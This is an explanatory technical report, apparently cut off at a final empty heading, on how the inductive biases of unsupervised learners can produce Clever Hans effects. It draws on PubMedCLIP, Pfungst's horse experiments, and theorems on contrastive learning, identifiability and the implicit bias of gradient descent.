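# How the inductive biases of unsupervised learning produce right answers for the wrong reasons

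## The claim and the ideas it needs

PubMedCLIP is a neural network that turns a medical image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that users can measure how similar two images are. It gives the chest X-rays of two patients with COVID-19 a high similarity, which is the right answer, but the similarity comes largely from text printed on both scans rather than from the lungs.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced the similarity to the text. They call this a Clever Hans effect, in which a model gives correct outputs on the available data by using features irrelevant to the intended task. Researchers had studied the effect mostly in supervised learning, where people label each training example with the answer they want. Unsupervised learning doesn't use such task labels. PubMedCLIP's developers used it to train the model on pairs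 of radiology images and captions, with no diagnosis as the target.

The usual explanation of a Clever Hans effect starts with the data. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list data artefacts first among its causes. Kauffmann and colleagues, however, write that in unsupervised models the effects are due "not so much" to the data as to the learning machine, which keeps the model from capturing the features a task needs even when data are plentiful. In their abstract, they make the milder claim that inductive biases are "a primary source" of the effects. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

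The disagreement affects how to fix the problem. If the data are the main cause, a hospital can crop the text off its scans and retrain the model. If the learning machine is the cause, some other artefact may well replace the text, and developers would need to change how they build and train the model.

### Clever Hans, with and without labels

The name comes from a horse called Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited in the first years of the twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof and seemed to read, spell and know the calendar. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested how it did this and described the results in *Clever Hans*, whose English edition appeared in 1911. When Pfungst used cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests if nobody present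 could see the card. Results for sums were similar, with 29 right answers out of 31 when the questioner knew the answer and 3 out of 31 when the questioner did not. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that tiredness could not explain the difference. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which it could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which it certainly could not. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads slightly upwards without noticing, and Hans stopped tapping in response.

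According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), machine learning researchers seldom formalise the effect, and when they do, they tend to assume labels. Pathak and colleagues write x for the input, y for the label and z for a spurious part of the input. The effect occurs when z correlates with y in the training data and the model learns a function of z alone, f(x) = g(z), instead of one that uses the relevant features.

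An unsupervised model has no y during training, so "right" can only mean agreement with a task that somebody applies the model to later. An encoder is a network Φ that maps an input x to a vector Φ(x), the representation of x. Kauffmann and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). For the task of finding COVID-19, the encoder is right if k is high for images from two patients who both have the disease. It is right for the wrong reason if k is high because of parts of the images that have nothing to do with the disease.

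By this definition, a representation can be wrong only for a particular task. An encoder that matches scans by their lettering would do well at sorting an archive by hospital. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge this about encoders that respond to people in photographs. They say that responding to people may be useful for many tasks, but becomes a fault when the task is to tell species of fish apart and the encoder has lost information about the fish.

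Finding an irrelevant feature in the representation also doesn't show that the model relies on it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for presence and reliance separately, using the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. For presence, they trained a linear classifier to predict a trace, such as the compression setting, from the representation. For reliance, they compared recognition accuracy in two cases, one where images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image and one where images of the wrong classes did. A large gap between the two accuracies means that the trace interferes with recognition, and of the two measurements, only this gap is direct evidence of a wrong reason.

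### Kinds of unsupervised learner

Unsupervised models differ in what they output, and so in what a wrong reason looks like. A contrastive encoder outputs a vector. SimCLR, a well-known example, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it, shifting its colours and blurring it. Training then pulls the vectors of two copies of the same image together and pushes the vectors of different images apart. The encoder can use any feature that survives the alterations and distinguishes the images, whether or not that feature matters to a later user. Barlow Twins also matches altered copies, but it uses a different method to avoid giving every image the same vector. CLIP, the model PubMedCLIP is based on, matches each image with its caption. Whether a caption is a label is partly a matter of convention. Stojnić and colleagues class training on captions as "semantic supervision", while Kauffmann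 and colleagues count CLIP as unsupervised. This report also counts CLIP as unsupervised, because nobody wrote the captions for the later task.

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short vector and reconstructs the input from it. Training minimises its loss, which is the reconstruction error. If that error is summed over all pixels, a large background can contribute more to the loss than a small tumour.

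A density model assigns each input x a probability density p(x), and training raises log p(x) on the training examples. People use such models to generate new examples and to flag low-density inputs as abnormal. An image might get a high density because it is smooth, whatever it depicts.

Distance-based anomaly detectors are simpler. One of them, which Kauffmann and colleagues call D2Neighbors, gives an image x the score f(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖², where the uⱼ are training images without defects and softmin is a smoothed minimum. A high score means that x is far from all of these images. The squared distance adds up differences pixel by pixel, so background noise contributes to the score along with the crack that the inspector wants to find. The model doesn't use gradient descent, so gradient descent can't be the cause of this sensitivity to noise.

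A next-token predictor reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the Clever Hans audit, lists GPT, Llama and CLIP as products of unsupervised methods. A next-token predictor could be right for the wrong reason if it predicted the next word from a repeated phrase rather than from the meaning of the passage.

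### Four sources, and two senses of "inductive bias"

According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), how easy a solution is for a machine to learn depends on the training data, loss function, architecture and optimisation. Any of these can lead the machine to a right answer for the wrong reason.

Two features can be inseparable in the data. If every scan of a sick patient carries lettering and no other scan does, nothing in the scans shows whether the user means the sickness or the lettering.

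The objective is the loss together with the rule that makes training pairs or targets, so it includes augmentation, the deliberate alteration of training images. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's cropping lets the encoder ignore a fish that someone is holding, because the person in the middle of the photograph is enough to match two crops of it reliably.

The architecture is the fixed form of the model: its layers and activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions applied between layers) or, in D2Neighbors, the choice of distance. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights. It is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps, each lowering the loss on a few examples. Many settings of the weights may reach the same low loss, and the optimiser ends at one of them. Work on supervised networks describes two tendencies to reach some settings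 rather than others, called simplicity bias and implicit regularisation.

The borders between the four are partly conventional. Kauffmann and colleagues insert a blur filter at the input of an anomaly detector, where it acts on every image in training and in use, so it counts as a change to the architecture. Stojnić and colleagues blur images only during training, as an augmentation, so the blur counts as part of the objective.

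The term "inductive bias" is more ambiguous. Geirhos and colleagues discuss all four ingredients under that heading, including training data. Kauffmann and colleagues locate the biases in "the model and learning algorithm", but their examples include distortions that come from the training objective. These are wide uses of the term. From here on, unless the text marks the wide sense, "inductive bias" has a narrow sense and means a preference due to the architecture or the optimiser, with the data and the objective already given.

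How much the original evidence supports the claim depends on which sense of "inductive bias" is used. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute their encoders' wrong reasons to SimCLR's cropping and to CLIP's task of matching images to captions, both of which are part of the objective. For their anomaly detectors, they point to the form of the model. They do not compare optimisers. In the narrow sense, the claim therefore has direct support from the anomaly detectors and much less from the encoders.

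### Why ordinary testing misses the effect

Developers normally check a model on examples set aside before training. These come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same artefacts, so a model that relies on the artefacts passes. Pathak and colleagues list this kind of split among the causes of the effect because it hides the reliance. The horse's audiences had the same problem. They could ask Hans new questions, and even bring new questioners, but the questioner still knew the answer and moved his head.

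Stojnić and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in a supervised experiment. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then recompressed a chosen share of each class with that class's setting and the rest with random settings, and trained the same network on versions with different shares. As the share grew, accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way. On the original test images, accuracy held steady while the share was small and fell clearly once it was large. Someone who saw only the results on the recompressed test images would have concluded that the models were getting better.

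The check is even weaker in unsupervised learning. A held-out loss measures how well an encoder matches crops or captions, but later users will apply the encoder to other tasks. At that stage, there may also be no labels for finding a group of patients on whom the model fails.

The flaw also carries over to downstream models, which are built on the representation. Kauffmann and colleagues trained one such model, a linear classifier, with labels on the vectors from PubMedCLIP. A downstream model can take the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ, a weighted sum of the similarities between a new scan x and the training scans xᵢ, plus a constant. If lettering drives the similarities, it will drive f too, unless the weights αᵢ happen to cancel its effect. Labels can help if the representation still carries usable information about the lungs, because training can then give that information more weight,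 but not if the information is missing, a condition known as feature suppression. BIFOLD points out that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, which is the starting point of so many other systems that the institute calls such models a "single point of failure". A team can correct its own classifier, but Kauffmann and colleagues object that the work would have to be repeated for every new task.

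### What would isolate each source

To find which ingredient produced a wrong reason, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other three fixed, much as Pfungst changed only what the questioner knew. Stojnić and colleagues did this for the data. They drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from the web collection LAION and trained the same network on each with CLIP's loss. The sets differed in how closely the topic of a caption went with camera details such as aperture and exposure. On Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, they stood at 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The set with the strongest association consistently gave the encoder most prone to interference from camera traces, and the set with the weakest tended to give less interference than the natural sample. So the data matter even when the machine stays the same. (To change the association the experimenters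 had to change the mix of topics as well, so the result isolates the data more cleanly than it isolates the correlation.)

The same group again trained with labels, this time changing only the augmentation. Adding colour shifts, blur and conversion to grey together made a network much less sensitive to both camera and compression traces, which is a result about the objective.

For architecture, a supervised experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) comes close to the ideal. Each training image was a collage of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a small photograph, and either tile was enough to predict the label. Changing only the activation function shifted the network's reliance from one tile towards the other.

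Evidence about the optimiser is harder to get. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a supervised problem with a particular network and kind of data, a spurious feature competes with the intended one under SGD and eventually suppresses it. Attributing this result to SGD would also require showing that another optimiser produces a different result on the same problem. Experiments in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) do vary the optimiser, and find that its importance depends on what is measured. The optimiser and the frequency of the skew in the data mattered for how much the network forgot the intended features, while dataset and architecture mattered most for where in the network the spurious features were located.

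None of this shows how much of the problem comes from the data and how much from the model's inductive biases. Stojnić and colleagues hold the data responsible, but they also say that networks pick up camera traces because the traces are simpler than the content of a picture and optimisation favours simple signals. A model can't exploit a correlation that isn't in the data, but one with different inductive biases might have ignored this one. The narrow claim therefore needs evidence that a model comes to rely on different features when the architecture or the optimiser changes while the data and the objective stay the same.

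Released models rarely allow that comparison. For example, the versions of CLIP and SimCLR that Kauffmann and colleagues examined share a basic architecture but differ in both training data and objective. An intervention that only partly works can also mislead. Pfungst also ran 108 tests with smaller blinders, and in 39 of them he could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those 39 right, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that he did not need to see the questioner. In neural networks, a new architecture or optimiser often fits the objective better or worse than the old one, and the features may change only for that reason. A clean comparison therefore has to match the two models at the same training loss.

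## Proofs that the objective does not determine which features are learned

In contrastive learning, the training loss does not determine which features a model learns. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that one encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while discarding a feature completely, and that another can reach the same loss while keeping it. Comparing two models at the same training loss can therefore reveal differences in the features they learned.

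### Two encoders with the same loss

Robinson and colleagues suppose that n independent features z¹, …, zⁿ generate each example through a map x = g(z). The map is injective, so different feature values always give different examples. An encoder f sends x to a point on the unit sphere. Fixing one feature zʲ and letting the others vary gives a distribution of outputs f(x) over the sphere. The encoder suppresses feature j if this distribution is the same for every value of zʲ. It distinguishes feature j if different values of zʲ always give distributions that don't overlap. Many encoders fall between these two extremes.

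The loss is InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss that SimCLR uses in a closely related form. Take an altered copy x of one example, a second altered copy x⁺ of the same example, and altered copies x₁⁻, …, xₘ⁻ of m other examples, known as negatives. Then

L_m(f) = E[ −log ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ) ],

where E denotes an average and the temperature τ is a positive constant. With many negatives the loss grows like log m. Subtracting log m and adding the constant 1/τ gives the limit

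L(f) = (1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ),

in which the inner average runs over x⁻. (Robinson and colleagues print a different constant, which has no effect on which encoders are optimal.) The first part, the alignment term, is zero when both copies of an example always get the same vector. The second, the uniformity term, is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere, a result that Robinson and colleagues take from Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola.

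Their Proposition 1 assumes that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, and that alterations never turn two different examples into the same input. Let fₖ be the encoder that outputs only zᵏ. Its alignment term is zero because both copies come from the same zᵏ, and its uniformity term is as low as possible because zᵏ is uniform. So fₖ is optimal for every k. The encoder fⱼ distinguishes feature j, while any other fₖ suppresses it, since zᵏ is independent of zʲ.

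Suppose each picture shows an arrow whose hue h is an angle on the colour wheel and whose orientation θ is a second, independent angle. Both angles are uniform, and the alterations add only faint noise from which h and θ remain readable. One encoder outputs (cos h, sin h) and another outputs (cos θ, sin θ). Both have an alignment term of 0. For two random pictures, either encoder gives a dot product of cos δ, with δ uniform on the circle. At τ = 1 the average of exp(cos δ) is I₀(1) ≈ 1.266, where I₀ is a modified Bessel function, so both encoders have a uniformity term of log I₀(1) ≈ 0.236. The loss rules out an encoder that gives every picture the same vector, which would score 1, but it doesn't rule out one that outputs the angle h + θ, which also scores 0.236. By the definition above, that encoder suppresses both hue and orientation, because h + θ is uniform when either angle is held fixed.

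A circle has little room for two features. Whether a larger output breaks the tie in favour of keeping both depends on which functions the encoder can compute, and therefore on its architecture. In four dimensions, an encoder can output (cos h, sin h, cos θ, sin θ)/√2, which keeps both features and has a uniformity term of about 0.1231. The hue encoder's term is still 0.236 if its outputs stay on a circle. But the proposition covers all measurable functions, a much larger class than networks compute in practice. Some of these functions are highly discontinuous and scatter the hue alone evenly over the whole four-dimensional sphere, reaching the minimum of about 0.1225.

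The designer can also break the tie through the objective. If the alterations rotate the hue at random, the hue encoder's alignment term rises from 0 to 1, which brings its total to 1.236, while the orientation encoder's total stays at 0.236. This works only if the designer has thought of the irrelevant feature and knows how to alter it.

An objective can even force suppression. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that if the example and all its negatives have the same values for some set S of features during training, every minimiser of the limiting loss suppresses S. The encoder minimises this loss by spreading its outputs evenly over the whole sphere for each value of the shared features. The distribution of outputs is then the same for every value, which is the definition of suppression. If the arrows in each comparison had a single hue, the hue encoder would give them all the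 same vector and score 1. Robinson and colleagues use the result to explain why training on harder negatives improved some features while worsening others in their experiments.

In this set-up the features are independent, so an encoder can lose a feature without any spurious correlation in the data. This loss alone is not a Clever Hans effect, because the hue encoder would be useless on such data for telling which way an arrow points, and a user would soon notice. Its answers become right only on data where hue and orientation are correlated. They are then right because of the correlation, and they rest on the wrong feature because of whatever selected the hue encoder over the orientation encoder.

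### What single examples leave open

Models that learn from single examples face a similar problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied autoencoders meant to disentangle the factors behind the data by giving each its own coordinate. Their Theorem 1 applies to any vector of factors z that has a density and at least two components, all independent. Infinitely many one-to-one maps f leave the distribution of z unchanged, yet make every component of f(z) depend on every component of z. Either z or f(z) could therefore have generated the same data. A method given only the examples x, however many, cannot determine which set of factors is the true one, and a representation that separates one set must mix the other.

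The simplest case is a two-dimensional Gaussian. Let z₁ be the size of a tumour and z₂ the brightness of the scan, as independent standard normal variables. Their joint density, (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45° gives w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which are also independent standard normal variables. A model could therefore find w₁ and w₂ just as well as z₁ and z₂. Raising w₁ by one unit makes the tumour larger and the scan brighter, each by about 0.71. For a distribution that isn't symmetric under rotation, such as a uniform one, transforming each component into a normal variable, rotating, and transforming back gives the same result.

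For the Clever Hans effect, a plain rotation is harmless because it preserves every dot product between representations, and a linear classifier can undo it. The theorem also allows more harmful maps, such as one that rotates each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. This map still leaves the Gaussian unchanged, but it changes the similarities between points at different distances. If the angle grows fast enough, no linear classifier can recover the size of the tumour.

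Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven data sets, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, all with the same architecture and optimiser. Seeds and hyperparameters seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the group found no way to identify the good models without ground-truth labels. Changing the seed changes neither the data nor the objective, so differences between seeds are expected if training can end at several different solutions.

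They conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases on the models, to single out a set of solutions, and on the data sets, so that these solutions match the true factors. They don't claim that disentanglement is impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

### Guarantees that leave out the architecture

The theorems so far compare encoders by their features, but a user might care only about whether a classifier built on the encoder works. Several groups had tried to prove that a low contrastive loss ensures this. Their guarantees bound the downstream error in terms of the data, the augmentations, the contrastive loss and the number d of output dimensions. The bounds don't include the optimiser or the function class, which is the set of functions the architecture can compute. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive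 Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved that such guarantees become vacuous when augmented views of different examples never overlap, which is the same no-collision condition that Robinson and colleagues assume.

The proof starts with N scans, half from healthy patients and half from sick ones, and an encoder that places the two groups on opposite sides of a plane. It then shuffles the vectors at random, so that the views of each scan get the vectors that belonged to the views of some other scan. This defines a new encoder, because no view could have come from two scans. The argument is simplest if every scan goes through the same random alterations, as it does with cropping and colour shifts. The contrastive loss depends on which views come from the same scan, not on who is sick, so the shuffle leaves it unchanged while mixing the healthy and sick groups together. A linear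 classifier in d dimensions can divide N points in only about Nᵈ of the 2ᴺ possible ways, so when d is small compared with N, it can almost never separate the two groups after a random shuffle.

Saunshi and colleagues show that for any encoder, some other encoder has an equal or lower contrastive loss but a classification error of at least 1/2 − O(√(d log N / N)), which is close to guessing. An accuracy guarantee that holds for every encoder with a low loss must also hold for this one, so the guaranteed accuracy can't be much better than guessing.

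The result doesn't require perfect separation. The bound in a 2021 guarantee by Jeff HaoChen and colleagues is divided by an eigenvalue λ, which measures how densely overlapping views connect the examples and is zero when there is no overlap. If a classifier can identify the source of a view with an error rate of at most ε, then λ is at most 2ε/(1 − d/N). In a test on small photographs, Saunshi and colleagues' classifiers picked the source out of 5,000 images of the same class more than 99.5% of the time. With ε = 0.005 and d far below N, λ is at most about 0.01, which makes the bound at least about a hundred times larger than it would be at λ = 1.

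They also prove a positive result for linear encoders. In their example, each input has many coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the first coordinate. The augmentation leaves the first k coordinates alone and shrinks the rest by a random positive factor. The signs of a view reveal the whole input, so views of different inputs never overlap, and any guarantee that ignores the function class is vacuous. But for a linear encoder, the downstream error is at most 32k times the gap between its spectral contrastive loss (a relative of InfoNCE) and the lowest loss that any linear encoder can reach. A linear encoder that reaches this minimum therefore makes no downstream errors. The data and objective are the same whether or not the encoder has to be linear, and the theorems assume unlimited data, so the difference comes entirely from the function class.

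HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, explain how a limited function class determines which features are learned. They treat every augmented view as a point in a graph and weight the connection between two points by how often they occur as a pair from the same example. Clusters are groups of points with few connections to other groups. A set of clusters is "minimal implementable" if some encoder in the class gives each cluster its own constant output and no encoder in the class can split a cluster into well-separated parts. Such a cluster may contain natural subclusters that the architecture can't separate.

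Suppose each two-dimensional data point has a horizontal coordinate of 1 or −1, and augmentation leaves that coordinate unchanged but rescales the vertical one without changing its sign. The points then form four clusters, one in each quadrant. A linear function that is constant on the upper-left cluster cannot depend on the vertical coordinate, so it has the same value on the lower-left cluster. A linear encoder that gives all views of a point the same output can therefore separate only left from right, whereas an unrestricted encoder can divide the four clusters in any way.

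HaoChen and Ma consider data with m minimal implementable clusters and an encoder with m outputs. They bound the squared error of the best linear classifier by (α/β) · P_max/(P_min − α), where α bounds the probability that a pair straddles two clusters, β measures how hard it is for the function class to split a cluster, and P_max and P_min are the shares of the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equal clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.01. The theorem covers only tasks whose label is constant on each cluster.

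Restricting the function class can make a very large difference. Suppose inputs have 20 coordinates, augmentation leaves three of them unchanged, and the label equals one of those three. HaoChen and Ma show that if a linear encoder with three outputs minimises the loss, a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from those outputs. If the function class is unrestricted, then for any number of outputs up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288, there is still some minimiser from which no linear classifier can achieve a squared error below 1, the error from always answering 0.

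Restricting the encoder class can also produce features that don't suit the task. If the label is the product of two of the unaltered coordinates, no linear classifier on a linear encoder's outputs can compute it. HaoChen and Ma's theorem for ReLU networks, a nonlinear class, covers this task with eight outputs. They also warn that a limited class with too many outputs may fill the representation with "wrong features" and omit the right ones. A restriction may also leave important features tied. Suppose augmentation preserves both the disease x₁ and the lettering x₂, and a linear encoder has a single output. Every combination a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ with a₁² + a₂² = 1 reaches a loss of zero. The architecture excludes the coordinates that augmentation alters, but the optimiser and the starting weights determine whether the encoder learns disease, lettering or a mixture of the two.

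### When contrastive learning recovers the factors

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers all the factors behind the data, up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. This is an identifiability result, meaning that the observations determine the factors up to a simple transformation.

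The theorem assumes that the factors z are uniform on a sphere and generate the data through an injective map. Given z, the factors z̃ of the paired example follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the sphere centred at z, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The theorem also assumes that the encoder is flexible enough to match this distribution and that training reaches the exact minimum with unlimited negatives. With unlimited negatives, the loss is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of pairs and the one that the encoder implies. These distributions are equal at the minimum, so the encoder must preserve dot products between factors, which means that its output is a rotation or reflection of the true factors.

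Proposition 1 still holds because it assumes a different kind of pair. In Robinson and colleagues' set-up, both views have exactly the same factors, so the pairs contain no information about which values are close together. Zimmermann and colleagues' pairs differ in every factor, with small differences more common than large ones. An encoder that output only the hue could not reproduce those frequencies.

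Other theorems relax some of these requirements. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a result by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues for augmentations that change only some factors. If the designer knows how many factors stay unchanged, every smooth minimiser recovers exactly those factors, up to an invertible map. The smoothness requirement excludes the discontinuous encoders that scatter one feature over a whole sphere, so part of this guarantee comes from a restriction on the encoder.

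Recent results extend recovery beyond contrastive losses. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that methods that predict one representation from another recover the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), if the predictor has an assumed Gaussian or von Mises–Fisher form and covers the space of factors. *DSReg* (2026) cites a theorem by Klindt and colleagues that LeJEPA, another predictive method, recovers the factors up to a rotation under Gaussian conditions. This is the same ambiguity as in the tumour example.

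The assumption most clearly at odds with practice is that paired examples differ in every factor. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) call the relevant requirement the diversity condition, which says that the pairing must be able to reach, from almost any starting point, every region of factor values that has positive probability. They observe that real augmentations rarely meet this condition. Designers choose crops and colour shifts that keep the subject of the picture the same.

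If some factors u stay fixed within each pair and only the others, v, vary, the faithful encoders are no longer optimal. Zaliaduonis and colleagues construct a better one by multiplying v by a number slightly below 1 and rescaling the result to unit length. This brings the two members of a pair closer together, and for a small enough distortion the gain in alignment exceeds the drop in uniformity. They also tried to fix this by drawing negatives that share u with the example. Faithful encoders then reach the minimum again, but the theorem doesn't rule out other encoders that also reach it.

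Their experiments used artificial data with factors on a sphere. They measured recovery by R², which is 1 when a linear fit recovers the factors completely. While the condition held, a generic network reached an R² of at least 0.99 for all five ways of generating the data. When they held one coordinate fixed within each pair, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five, and averaged 0.72 with wide variation for the fifth. The repaired loss brought the generic network's R² to between 0.60 and 0.65. An encoder built to mirror the inverse of the generator, trained with the original loss, reached at least 0.88 in the four cases where such an encoder exists.

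The last comparison changes the architecture and holds the data and the objective fixed, so it shows that architecture can determine whether an encoder finds the factors. But the successful encoder had the answer largely built in, and no one knows how to build in the answer for photographs or X-rays. The group's theorem also implies that the faithful solution doesn't have the lowest loss, so the two encoders may have ended at different losses.

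Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that real data are unlikely to match their assumed distribution exactly, but report near-linear recovery even under severe mismatch. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) write that identifiability assumptions can rarely be verified and that most guarantees fail under mild violations. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) reports experiments in which recovery became unreliable when the data partly violated the assumptions of earlier theorems. These positions are compatible if the effect on recovery depends on the kind of violation. Pairs still carry information about every factor when their distribution has a different shape from the one assumed, but they carry none about distances along a factor that never varies within a pair.

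Even full recovery would not prevent a Clever Hans effect. The lettering on a scan is one of the factors that generated it, and cropping and blurring often leave the lettering readable, so the encoder recovers it by von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem. Two scans may then still come out similar because of their lettering. A faithful encoder also preserves the state of the lungs, so a downstream classifier trained on suitable labels could learn to use that and ignore the lettering. This would be impossible if the encoder had suppressed the information about the lungs.

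### The objection that every learner needs a bias

Every learner needs an inductive bias, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem proves for disentanglement. When many solutions fit equally well, something has to choose among them, whether the result is good or bad. Blaming an inductive bias for a wrong reason may therefore seem to explain little.

Non-uniqueness shows that the objective leaves a choice of features, but not that the choice made is bad. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that, despite the impossibility theorem, some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than to a mixture of them. In Saunshi and colleagues' example, the classifier succeeds because of the linear restriction, and the encoders that fail are available only because the unrestricted class doesn't favor any encoder over another. Too weak a bias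 can therefore lead a model to wrong reasons as easily as a harmful one can.

The proofs also don't establish how often training ends at a bad minimiser. The shuffled encoder of Saunshi and colleagues is a theoretical construction, and training may never bring an ordinary network close to it.

These theorems alone do not make the claim that inductive biases cause Clever Hans effects testable. The claim must also include a specific preference, for example for features that are simple to compute, and a prediction of how changing the architecture or optimiser will alter the features a model uses. If networks with very different architectures all relied on the lettering at the same loss, this narrow claim would lose support for that case, and the data or the objective would be the better place to look for the cause.

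## What supervised learning established about simplicity bias and implicit regularisation

Research on supervised learning has identified several specific preferences of trained models, and one of them already appears in a single equation. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and the target 5. Training has to solve

w₁ · 1 + w₂ · 2 = 5.

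Infinitely many pairs of weights let a linear model map the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 to the target of 5, including (5, 0), which ignores the second input, and (0, 2.5), which ignores the first. Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1, 2). The second input then contributes 4 of the 5 units of output, only because its value is twice as large. If x₁ represented a tumour and x₂ the lettering on a scan, the model would correctly output 5 for this scan, but it would output 1 if the lettering were cropped out.

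The result follows from the direction of the steps. For the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input vector (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), where the only solution is (1, 2). This is the minimum-norm solution, with squared weights that add up to 5, compared with 6.25 for (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0). With more examples, the weights stay in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) give the same argument for matrices in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*. If gradient descent starts at zero and fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution whose squared entries have the smallest sum.

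Neither the example nor the loss singles out (1, 2). Other ways of training reach other solutions, all with a loss of zero:

| Training procedure | Weights reached | Output from the larger input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 80% |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 40% |
| Equal steps in both weights from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 67% |
| Changing w₁ alone from (0, 0) | (5, 0) | 0% |
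| Gradient descent on u₁ and u₂, where w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², from equal values near zero | close to (0, 2.5) | almost 100% |

The third and fourth rows change the optimiser. The last row changes the form of the model, and its result follows from a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues that such a model reaches the smallest sum of absolute weights. All the rows use the same data and objective, so they provide the comparison needed for the narrow claim, on a very small scale. The data still matter, because if the second input were halved, gradient descent from zero would divide the output equally.

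### The maximum-margin classifier

Classifiers are usually trained with a different loss, such as the logistic loss, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, 1 or −1. If a linear model can separate the two classes, scaling up the weights that separate them always lowers this loss, so no finite weights minimise it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that under gradient descent the weights then grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples. As the weights grow, e^(−u) shrinks fastest for the examples far from the boundary, so the closest ones eventually supply nearly all of the gradient. If the training set consists of (1, 2) with label 1 and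 (−1, −2) with label −1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), and the larger input again supplies 80% of the output.

The theorem requires separable data, a small enough step size and a loss with an exponential tail, but it holds from any starting point. In the group's experiments, adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the direction. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, also reached zero training error but in a different direction, which is direct evidence that the choice of optimiser affects the direction.

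Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, while the distance to that direction falls only like 1/log t. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its training error had fallen to 0.07% after 400 passes through the data. Over the next 3,600 passes, its error on new images still fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending the margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant.

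### Low rank and low frequency

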